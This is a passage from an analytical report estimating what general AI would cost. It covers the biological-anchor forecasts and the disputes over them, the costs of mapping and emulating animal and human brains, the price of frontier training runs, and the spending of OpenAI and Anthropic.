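| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

On this basis, he expected AI as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032, and gave general AI about a 75 per cent chance of arriving by 2032. He did not think enlarging existing models would be enough, but he regarded new ideas as cheap and hardware as the constraint.

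The animals fall in a sensible order among themselves, and so do the networks, but putting the two groups on one list is harder to justify. AlphaGo comes between a lizard and a cat, though it can do only one thing, which neither animal can do. Cannell also judged the abilities himself. Because the scale covers fourteen powers of ten, his human figure could be a hundred times too low without changing the order of the list, yet that error would raise the price of a human-level system from $6 million to $600 million.

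GPT-4 provides a check on the list's estimates for humans. OpenAI trained it with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Cannell's figure for a person and twenty times Cotra's unadjusted figure for a human lifetime. GPT-4 still fell well short of the stricter definitions of general AI. By those definitions, a human lifetime of computing was not enough with the methods of the time, and Cotra was right to adjust the figure upwards.

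### GPT-3 times a thousand

In a 2022 forum post, an anonymous writer estimated the cost more simply, by scaling up from GPT-3. Training GPT-3 had cost about $12 million, on the higher of two estimates the writer found, and had used as much computing as a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for ten years. The writer took a high estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and noted that ten-year-olds are generally intelligent. Ten years at that speed is a thousand times GPT-3's computing, which should cost $12 billion. The writer then raised this to perhaps $100 billion, because a project on that scale would have to outbid other buyers for scarce chips. If four years of experience were enough, the estimate would fall to $40 billion.

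The estimate is useful mainly for showing how quickly it went out of date. It multiplied GPT-3's $12 million training cost, which bought only about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar, instead of using a current price for computing. A thousand times GPT-3's training compute is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would cost about $600 million at the rate implied by GPT-4's $40 million training cost, and less than $200 million on the $30,000 chip.

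The other assumption, that a child's ten years of computing would be enough, is essentially the lifetime anchor with a faster brain and a shorter childhood. The faster brain happens to make the estimate about 300 times Cotra's 10²⁴, close to the thousandfold margin she added deliberately.

### Whether brains and chips are comparable

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the case made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who rejects the whole approach because brains and computers use their resources so differently. He argues that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that general AI must arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He sees no better reason to expect it when they can perform as many operations as a brain. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant.

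Cotra's own examples show how large the differences are. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft, on about 10,000 human lifetimes of play, while a professional player needs a few years. But the training took only about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what one human brain performs in 32 years. Since AlphaStar needed thousands of times more experience than a person but less computing, no single ratio between brains and chips fits both comparisons.

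Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned Cotra's work, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique is directed at assumptions she did not make, such as that developers would build AI by copying a brain or rerunning evolution. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific complaints he had heard but defended the anchors as limits, since a cleverer method would need less computing than a clumsy one. Cotra gave about an 80 per cent chance that the long-horizon amount or less would be enough, and 90 per cent for the evolution amount.

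This reply works better for dates than for budgets. Falling prices can make even a very high ceiling affordable after some decades, so the ceiling is still useful for forecasts about this century. But a ceiling of $6 × 10¹⁹ is of little use in budgeting a project that has to raise money now.

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against the precise figures, where he and Cotra are not far apart, since her range covers more than ten powers of ten. They disagree over whether the brain helps narrow the estimate at all. The record so far partly favours Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computing, as she assumed, and that no new method has yet made the measurement meaningless. But it also credits Yudkowsky with correctly expecting faster progress than she did.

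### When the bill becomes affordable

Cotra did not expect anyone to pay the prices in the table, so she combined three trends to estimate when training would become affordable. First, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, starting from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. Second, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Third, she expected developers to become willing to spend more, with a $1 billion training run by 2025 and one of about $100 billion by 2040. She capped spending at 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, a share she based on the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

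The table below simplifies her calculation. In the table, the requirement for both anchors halves every 2.5 years, the budget doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling, and the American economy grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP the budget buys | Short horizon requires | Medium horizon requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10³³ |
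| 2035 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² |
| 2045 | 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The short-horizon model becomes affordable in about 2035, at about $30 billion, and the medium-horizon model in about 2045, at about $400 billion. Cotra's full calculation, which included all six anchors and their uncertainty, gave a probability of about 46 per cent by 2050, and she named 2050 as her median date.

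### Her forecasts against the record

Cotra's spending forecast has held up well. Hadshar compared it with a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which one team's median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $25 million. GPT-4 had already cost more than that. A single run may not have reached the $1 billion Cotra forecast for 2025, however. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing that year, and if final runs took a tenth of it, as in 2024, they cost about $900 million in total. Her figure for 2025 was therefore probably somewhat high, but on the right scale.

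Cotra underestimated the costs beyond the final run. She guessed that the full cost of a large project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, could be two to ten times the computing cost of the final run. At OpenAI, research computing alone had already reached ten times the cost of the final run, before any salaries. Estimating the cost of a whole programme from a brain anchor therefore requires multiplying the anchor's price by at least ten.

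Cotra's hardware projection gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. Renting a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for $2 an hour and using 30 per cent of that speed yields a similar figure, 5.4 × 10¹⁷. Owners of chips get more computation per dollar. Cotra later acknowledged that she had used the rental price of an ageing chip, that large companies pay two or three times less, and that developers had learned to use more of a chip's peak speed.

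Cotra's large error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Her forecast amounts to a 1.3-fold improvement each year, while Astral Codex Ten cites an estimate of threefold from Epoch AI's data. Over five years, these rates compound to about 4-fold and 240-fold. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classification programs, where the easy gains had already been made, and then lowered the rate further because she expected slower progress on general abilities. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

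The medium-horizon crossing in the table above moves from about 2045 to about 2030 with threefold improvement from 2020 and, as the same data suggest, 3.6-fold annual growth in available computing from 2025. John Crox also got 2030 after putting measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, partly because she thought a system able to automate AI research might be enough to transform the world and might not need long-horizon training.

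Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each data point in training, not the length of the task a finished model can do. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it argues that events have ruled out the short-horizon anchor because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being general AI. Developers trained language models mostly to predict the next word, a horizon of about a second, and those models went on to handle tasks that take people several hours. If anything, that makes the short-horizon anchor more likely, although developers now add training on longer tasks too.

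Adjusting for better algorithms changes the prices far more than the choice of chip does. Threefold improvement each year for six years cuts every requirement in Cotra's list about 730-fold by 2026. On the $30,000 chip, the adjusted lifetime anchor falls to $8 million. Many companies have spent far more than that, so the anchor is no longer credible for any definition of general AI that current systems fail to meet. The short-horizon anchor falls to about $8 billion, a little less than OpenAI spent on research computing in 2025. The medium-horizon anchor is still about $25 trillion, a fifth of the world's yearly output.

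If algorithms keep improving threefold a year and hardware 1.3-fold, the cost of any fixed anchor will fall about fourfold a year, and the medium-horizon run would cost about $100 billion in 2030. Neither trend is certain to last. Cotra may still be right to worry that gains on measurable tasks overstate gains in general ability. If algorithms improved only at her slower rate from 2026 on, the same run would cost about $3 trillion in 2030.

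## Estimating the cost of copying an animal or human brain

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's structure closely enough to behave as that brain does. Brain anchors, by contrast, use a few numbers from biology and leave the machine's design to its developers. In principle, emulation removes the need for a theory of intelligence, because the copy would include whatever makes the original intelligent.

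Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide brain emulation into three tasks: recording the activity of neurons in living animals, mapping the connections between neurons in a dead brain, and running a model built from both kinds of data.

The costs grow at different rates as brains get larger. Imaging costs depend on a brain's volume, checking costs on the number and shape of its neurons, and running costs mostly on its synapses. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but its brain has about 28,600 times the volume, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Scaling the cost of a fly map to a mouse by volume therefore gives an estimate 57 times higher than scaling it by neuron count. The ratios from mouse to human are closer, about 1,200 for neurons and 2,400 for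 volume.

### The price of a map

A connectome is a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons. To make one, researchers usually preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading.

The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million for the worm's 300 neurons. Recent maps of zebrafish larvae, which have about 100,000 neurons, cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron has therefore halved about every five years.

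A summary of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) gives budget thresholds of $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain. These are sums at which a project might become affordable, not estimates of what it would cost today. To meet them, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $14 for a mouse, with 70 million neurons, and about $1.16 for a human, with 86 billion. If it started at $100 and halved about every five years, it would reach those levels in about 15 and 34 years. The summary projects a much faster fall, to around $1 by 2030.

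The starting cost per neuron is also higher for mice than for fish larvae, because mouse neurons are larger and have more branches. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

### The dispute over the mouse

In 2023 Wellcome, a British medical research charity, published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. Schons, who led the emulation report, gives the plan's estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, with up to 17 years of work. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons. This brings the total to $8–22 billion, although Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives it as $10 billion.

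Most of the money would pay for people's time. Wellcome's summary, *Scaling up connectomics*, estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is just under three hours per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a large neuron in the mouse cortex can take 40 hours to proofread, but about three quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small.

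The cost also depends heavily on pay. Wellcome's range corresponds to $35 to $105 an hour. Zanichelli and colleagues assume $10 an hour for outsourced proofreaders. At that rate, the same labour would cost $2 billion.

Schons writes that the Wellcome figures made brain emulation seem absurd to him in 2023. He now thinks three new techniques could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

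Expansion microscopy reduces the cost of imaging. Researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells, which enlarges the connections enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. Payne expects this to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration that supports his estimate, in which a standard microscope imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that speed, 75 microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years. They would cost a little over $20 million, at roughly $300,000 each.

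Protein barcodes are meant to help with proofreading. E11 Bio, the non-profit laboratory where Payne works, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 proteins, which show up as different colours. Software can use the colours to recognise a neuron on both sides of a gap in the images.

The third technique, Google's PATHFINDER software, also reduces proofreading. It proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects those that would produce an implausible shape. Its developers reported that it let people proofread 84 times as much tissue in a given time. Payne expects more efficient software to cut the $800 million cost of alignment and tracing by a factor of 10 to 100.

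| Stage | Wellcome estimate | What would reduce it | Cost if it works as hoped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | Expansion microscopy, tenfold | $20–30 million |
| Alignment and tracing | $800 million | More efficient software, 10- to 100-fold | $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | PATHFINDER, 84-fold | $83–250 million |
| Total | $8–22 billion | | $110–360 million |

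Even if everything works, the total is above $100 million. This fits better with another estimate in the same essay, where Schons puts a first mouse brain map in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and each later one in the tens of millions. The total would fall to $100 million only if barcodes removed much of the remaining proofreading or proofreaders were very cheap.

The table's estimates also depend on the savings combining, which nobody has shown on a large piece of brain. PATHFINDER achieved its result on high-quality electron microscope images, not on expanded tissue. E11 Bio's demonstration covered about 0.01 cubic millimetres, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Its 18 proteins allow 262,144 combinations, but a mouse brain has 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also note that a leading virus for delivering such labels through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 per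 cent of cells. Payne plans to increase both the imaged volume and the variety of barcodes about tenfold each year. At that rate, the method would cover a mouse brain in five years, but he is forecasting the success of his own organisation's method.

Storage costs could also cancel out the savings. Payne notes that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so a cheap project would have to compress the images as they arrive.

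In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health backed a $33 million project, led by Harvard, to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. At the same price per cubic millimetre, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion. The grant also covers developing tools that later projects could reuse, so this figure may be too high. But it comes from a budget for a stated volume of tissue, whereas Schons's estimate combines the best results of separate demonstrations. For now, $1–2 billion is a sensible planning figure, and a few hundred million is the optimistic case.

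### From a map to a working emulation

Mapping the brain is a minor part of the cost of emulating a small animal. Schons expects a fruit fly map to cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars once software has largely automated proofreading. He estimates that a working emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons would still cost about $100 million, while the report's summary gives a figure in the low hundreds of millions. Most of that would pay for recording and scanning many animals, identifying the molecules in their neurons, and fitting the model to the data.

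| Brain | Map | Working emulation | Chips to run a simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | One |
| Mouse | $100 million (Schons) to $22 billion (Wellcome) | About $1 billion, in the 2030s | 20 |
| Human | About $100 billion | Tens of billions, by the late 2040s | 20,000 |

Schons warns that his emulation budgets could easily be ten times too low, and that human brain emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than he projects. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a research organisation with a co-author on the report, said human emulation was likely a few decades away.

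In the human row, the map costs more than the emulation that needs it because Schons priced them for different times. He got the map figure by multiplying the mouse figure by 1,000 at today's equipment prices, while his emulation budget is for a project about two decades from now. The cost of imaging also depends heavily on the type of microscope. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum post written with the help of an AI model, estimates that imaging a human brain would cost about $100 billion with electron microscopes and about $4 billion with expansion microscopy. The lower figure assumes a combination of speed and resolution that no existing microscope offers.

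Nobody can yet estimate the cost of recording the activity of a whole mammalian brain, because no method exists. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, with two readings a second from each. Schons assumes that a complete recording would need 200 readings a second from all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain, which is 7,000 times as much data. Brain tissue also scatters light, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the outer millimetre or so.

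A mouse emulation for $1 billion therefore depends on learning to predict what a neuron does from its shape and molecules. There is some evidence that this can work, as one experiment in the mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Schons thinks that finding out how far the approach can go would take a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars.

### The machines to run it

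The hardware for a mouse brain is cheap compared with the rest of the work. Schons estimates that the simplest useful model of a mouse brain would need about 20 AI chips, and a human one about 20,000. At $40,000 per chip, that is $800,000 for the mouse and $800 million for the human. Adding the data centre and four years of operation roughly doubles both figures, at the rate worked out for brain anchors.

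These numbers depend mainly on memory. Two or three chips may perform as many operations per second as a brain, on Carlsmith's estimate, but an emulation also has to store the state of every synapse and keep moving that data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model needs one to two terabytes. They also note that every two years, the processing speed of chips has tripled, while the speed at which they read memory has grown only 1.6-fold. A forecast based on the price per FLOP is therefore likely to overestimate how quickly the cost of emulation will fall.

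The amount of biological detail needed is a much larger uncertainty. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s, depending on how much of the chemistry the model must include. The 20,000-chip figure is for a model near the bottom of that range.

Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on about 14,000 chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, so at the slowest speed an hour of brain activity would take about five days. The team estimated the wiring from brain scans about a million times too coarse to show individual cells, so the model was not a copy of any person's brain.

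### What the Human Brain Project bought

The European Union backed an attempt to simulate the human brain before most of these techniques existed. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to build detailed models of rodent brain tissue. He then led the bid for the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years. Its best-known aim was to simulate an entire human brain within that decade.

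In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's narrow approach and its management. The project replaced its leadership the next year and moved towards building shared research tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €607 million, roughly half the planned sum. It produced detailed brain atlases, a digital research platform called EBRAINS and thousands of papers, but no simulation of a whole human brain.

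Blue Brain's later work remained far from that goal. Its most significant recent model, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, covers 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. The team had no complete map of the connections between neurons, so it inferred them from places where the neurons' branches came close together. Critics objected that the resulting wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense.

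Much of the €607 million paid for other neuroscience, so it is not the cost of a failed emulation. The budget was still far too small for the original goal of emulating a human brain on schedule. Even the full €1.2 billion would have covered only about a sixth of Wellcome's lowest total for mapping one mouse brain, and that total excludes recording the brain's activity and building a model.

### Testing the method on worms and flies

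The roundworm is the obvious test for copying a brain because researchers have had a map of its neural connections since 1986, but they still have no full emulation. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's about 300 neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards a chemical, but it cannot learn.

Part of the problem is missing activity data. The best recordings cover about half the worm's neurons for a few minutes at a time. One team trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict about 20 time steps of activity. From these results, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

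The map also leaves out chemical messages that bypass the synapses. Because of these messages, signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested when another team stimulated neurons one at a time and tested more than 23,000 pairs.

Schons replies that the worm is a harder test than its size suggests. Its head swings nearly twice its width every second, which makes neurons difficult to track. Zanichelli and colleagues add that no well-funded team has brought the necessary skills together. These explanations for the slow progress are fair, but they also mean that we can infer little from a map about how soon an emulation will follow.

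Results for the fruit fly are more encouraging. A 2024 model combined the fly's connectome with predictions of which neurons excite or inhibit others and a single adjustable number for the strength of all synapses. It got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. However, the tests concerned feeding and grooming, and most of the simulated brain stayed inactive. A wiring map seems to explain a good deal about brief, simple responses, but nobody has shown that it can produce a whole animal's behaviour.

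Learning is even harder to copy. Synapses change over hours and days, but the microscopes that show them in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each synapse only once. Most emulation models therefore keep connection strengths fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but could not form new memories. It would not meet a definition of general AI that includes learning a new job.

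Researchers could look for the missing rules by growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and measuring how their molecules change. The same post estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, which is several times Schons's entire budget for a mouse brain. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Most of this would be a one-time expense, because people's brains probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules.

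### What the price means for other routes

If emulation works, its price sets an upper limit on the cost of general AI. Nobody would need to pay more than Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars, or hundreds of billions if that estimate is ten times too low. This limit is far more useful than the one from the evolution anchor, but it applies only to a buyer who can wait until the 2040s or later. Extra money would buy more microscopes, but it would not speed up the chemistry or guarantee that researchers discover the learning rules.

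The cost of emulating a brain does not tell us the minimum cost of general AI. Schons compares language models to aircraft, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles. Developers may reach general AI for much less than the cost of an emulation, or spend more and fail, and neither result would show that the emulation estimate was wrong. Emulation research is also unlikely to make other methods much cheaper. According to a very rough estimate in the forum post, spending $100 million on emulation research would bring general AI forward by about a day.

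For animal-level AI, the cost of emulation includes the inborn abilities that the brain anchors mostly left out. Schons's $1 billion would pay for copying a mouse's inborn abilities from an existing brain, without repeating the evolution that produced them. The emulation would also be easier to judge, because researchers could compare its behaviour directly with that of real mice.

A human emulation would then have to compete with human workers on cost. At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running at human speed on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute's ceiling is five times the human cost, which is $500 an hour for a professional who costs $100 an hour. The emulation would have to become 80 times cheaper to meet that ceiling.

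## Estimating from what AI companies spend

AI companies already train models on a large scale, and some have begun to publish their accounts, so their spending is the best-documented basis for an estimate. Brain emulation, by contrast, depends on techniques that nobody has yet. The companies' current method is to train larger and larger neural networks, and an estimate based on their spending holds only if that method can produce general AI.

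### The price of one training run

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of an AI chip and add what the chip needs to work. A server costs about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and the network that joins the servers adds another 23 per cent:

cost per installed chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

They then charge the run for the value its chips lose while it lasts:

amortised cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

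A year has 8,760 hours. A continuous loss of value at a rate of 0.32 a year comes to the 28 per cent annual depreciation described earlier. The cost of electricity is a separate item, equal to the chip-hours multiplied by the power each chip draws and the price of a kilowatt-hour.

Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Suppose it used 60,000 chips for 120 days, or about 173 million chip-hours. If a bare chip cost $30,000, it cost about $60,500 installed. The run probably began in May 2024, when the H100 had been on sale for about 20 months, so the value of each installed chip had fallen to about $36,000. The run used up about $230 million of the chips' combined value. If each chip drew 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and power cost 8 cents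 per kilowatt-hour, electricity added $17 million.

| Way of paying for GPT-4.5's run | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the cluster | 60,000 chips × $60,500 | $3.6 billion |
| Rent it | 173 million chip-hours × $2 | $350 million |
| Own it and charge the run for its share | $230 million + $17 million | $250 million |

The purchase price matters to anyone who must raise the money before starting, while the amortised cost best measures what the run used up. OpenAI paid something closer to the rental price, because it owned hardly any computing hardware in 2024. Epoch AI's ranges are consistent with a rent of anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion.

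Rent also depends on the length of the contract. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half its computing bill. The company says short-term computing costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

The purchase price is harder to check, but it looks about right. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the buildings, though the data centre uses newer chips.

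Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, AI chips made up an average of 44 per cent of the amortised cost of a training run, the rest of the server 29 per cent, the network 17 per cent and electricity 9 per cent. A forecast based only on chip costs would therefore leave out more than half the total.

Cottier and colleagues include staff when they estimate the full cost of developing a model. They count the contributors named in its technical report, assume that a typical contributor spent a fifth of a working year on the model, and put a full year's pay, shares and benefits at about $330,000 per person. By this method, GPT-4's 284 contributors equal 57 full-time people, who cost $19 million a year. The estimate depends on how generously a company credits contributors. Google, for example, listed 941 for Gemini Ultra.

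### How fast the price is rising

From 2016 to 2023, the amortised cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues calculated that, at this rate, the first run to cost $1 billion would come by about the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate of 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that the computing used in a frontier run has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing bought by each dollar spent on chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Together, these figures imply that cost rises about 3.3-fold a year, which is close to the reported 3.5-fold.

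The cost of the most expensive runs has grown more slowly than either trend since GPT-4. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg finds that the record price in Epoch AI's database rose about tenfold in the three and a third years to July 2026, reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. That is only a doubling each year. GPT-4 was unusually expensive for its time, which makes later growth look slow, and the database has no prices for runs whose size nobody outside the company can estimate.

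OpenAI's budget suggests that some 2026 runs cost more than the database's record. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and that in 2025 it split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers. If that split holds, and final runs still take a tenth of research computing, OpenAI's final runs will cost about $2.5 billion in 2026. GPT-4.5 accounted for roughly 70 per cent of the $500 million that final runs cost in 2024. If OpenAI's most expensive run of 2026 takes a similar share, it will cost about $1.7 billion in rent.

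A fair range for the largest training run of 2026 is therefore $400 million to $1.7 billion. This is much less than some insiders expected. In April 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted single runs of close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion in 2025 or 2026.

### The unpaid authors

Neither the amortised nor the rental price covers the text a model learns from. Developers have taken most of it from the internet without paying. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to hire people to write the same amount. They assume a writer who types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. At that rate, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion.

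Even on these terms, the text cost at least ten times as much as the training for each of the 64 models examined. For GPT-4, the text cost $12 billion, about 300 times as much as the training.

The estimate is deliberately low. It values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, not counting printing. If all of GPT-4's text had cost as much per word as the encyclopaedia, the total would be nearly $5 trillion.

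Kandpal and Raffel treat the sum as a debt that developers owe to authors, but it is probably too high as an estimate of what a general AI project must pay. People wrote most of the text for other reasons, and would presumably accept much less to license it than to write it again. Many developers can train on the same text, so charging each of them the full $12 billion would pay for it many times over. Data belongs in a budget as a conditional expense, which would become large if courts or legislators required developers to pay every author. The expense would fall hardest on smaller companies. For three of the ten developers that Kandpal and Raffel checked, the estimate exceeded a year's revenue.

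### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts

According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, of which $10.6 billion went to Microsoft. The cost of running its products rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025. Revenue was about $13 billion, so the company had an operating loss of $21 billion. Its net loss was $39 billion, or $8 billion excluding restructuring charges and other non-cash items. None of these losses measures the cost of building AI, because each subtracts revenue from a total that includes advertising and customer service.

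Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing can mislead even more. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose as the company became more valuable. The operating loss was $1.3 billion. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in that period.

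| Company and period | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $34 billion | $21 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $21 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Over $12.6 billion | Over $8 billion |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI's quarterly loss comes from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), and Anthropic's quarterly expenses come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 expenses are calculated from the operating loss in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). They are well above the $9.7 billion that Epoch AI had inferred from a company projection, which used a measure of profit that leaves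 out the falling value of equipment and may also have left out share-based pay.

Computing took 56 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter. Another $2.0 billion was a charge for matching employees' charitable donations, which is unrelated to the cost of AI. That leaves $5.7 billion for salaries, share awards, marketing and everything else. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the number of employees as 5,300. At the $330,000 a year per employee that Cottier and colleagues assumed, staff would cost less than $0.5 billion for the quarter. The accounts do not separate salaries from the rest, but an estimate for a new project should probably allow for much higher pay.

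Investors have paid for only part of this spending. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion of its investors' money in its whole history. Sacra puts the amount raised at about $125 billion, which would mean Anthropic holds more money than investors have given it. Customers paid most of its costs, and employees accepted shares as part of their pay.

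OpenAI relies more on its investors. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, cites projections that OpenAI will spend about $278 billion more than it takes in from 2026 to 2030. A developer with nothing to sell during development, such as a government laboratory, would need funding for the full cost.

### Experiments and final runs

Research computing costs about ten times as much as final training runs because developers test an idea many times before they commit to it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as saying that a company wants to be sure its algorithm is right before it pays for a long run. The rest of the research budget goes to generating training data, studying basic questions, and training models that are never released.

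Epoch AI started its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending with leaked figures of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI guessed that the full research bill was $2 billion and added it to the training figure. The resulting estimate of $5 billion for research and training includes projections for the last quarter of the year.

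Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model takes only 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final run. On that basis, they estimated that the hardware for developing GPT-4 cost $90 million, compared with $40 million for the final run alone. OpenAI's multiple of ten is higher partly because a company's research budget also pays for models that it will release years later or not at all. A project starting from nothing would have to pay for that work too, so ten is the safer multiple.

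This ratio compares spending, and the ratio of computing operations is lower because a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs. Denain and Wu point out that chips are idle more often during experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

The audited accounts provide a check on these estimates. Epoch AI's figures for research computing are $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, or 64 and 47 per cent of OpenAI's research and development spending. Cottier and colleagues found that hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of development costs for earlier models, so the two methods agree closely on computing's share of the total.

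### A total for OpenAI

A programme total for OpenAI should include all its research and development but leave out sales and the cost of serving customers. The accounts cover only 2024 and 2025, so estimates for other years need assumptions.

| Period | Research and development | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | $5 billion | Each earlier year 2.5 times smaller than the next |
| 2024 | $7.8 billion | Accounts |
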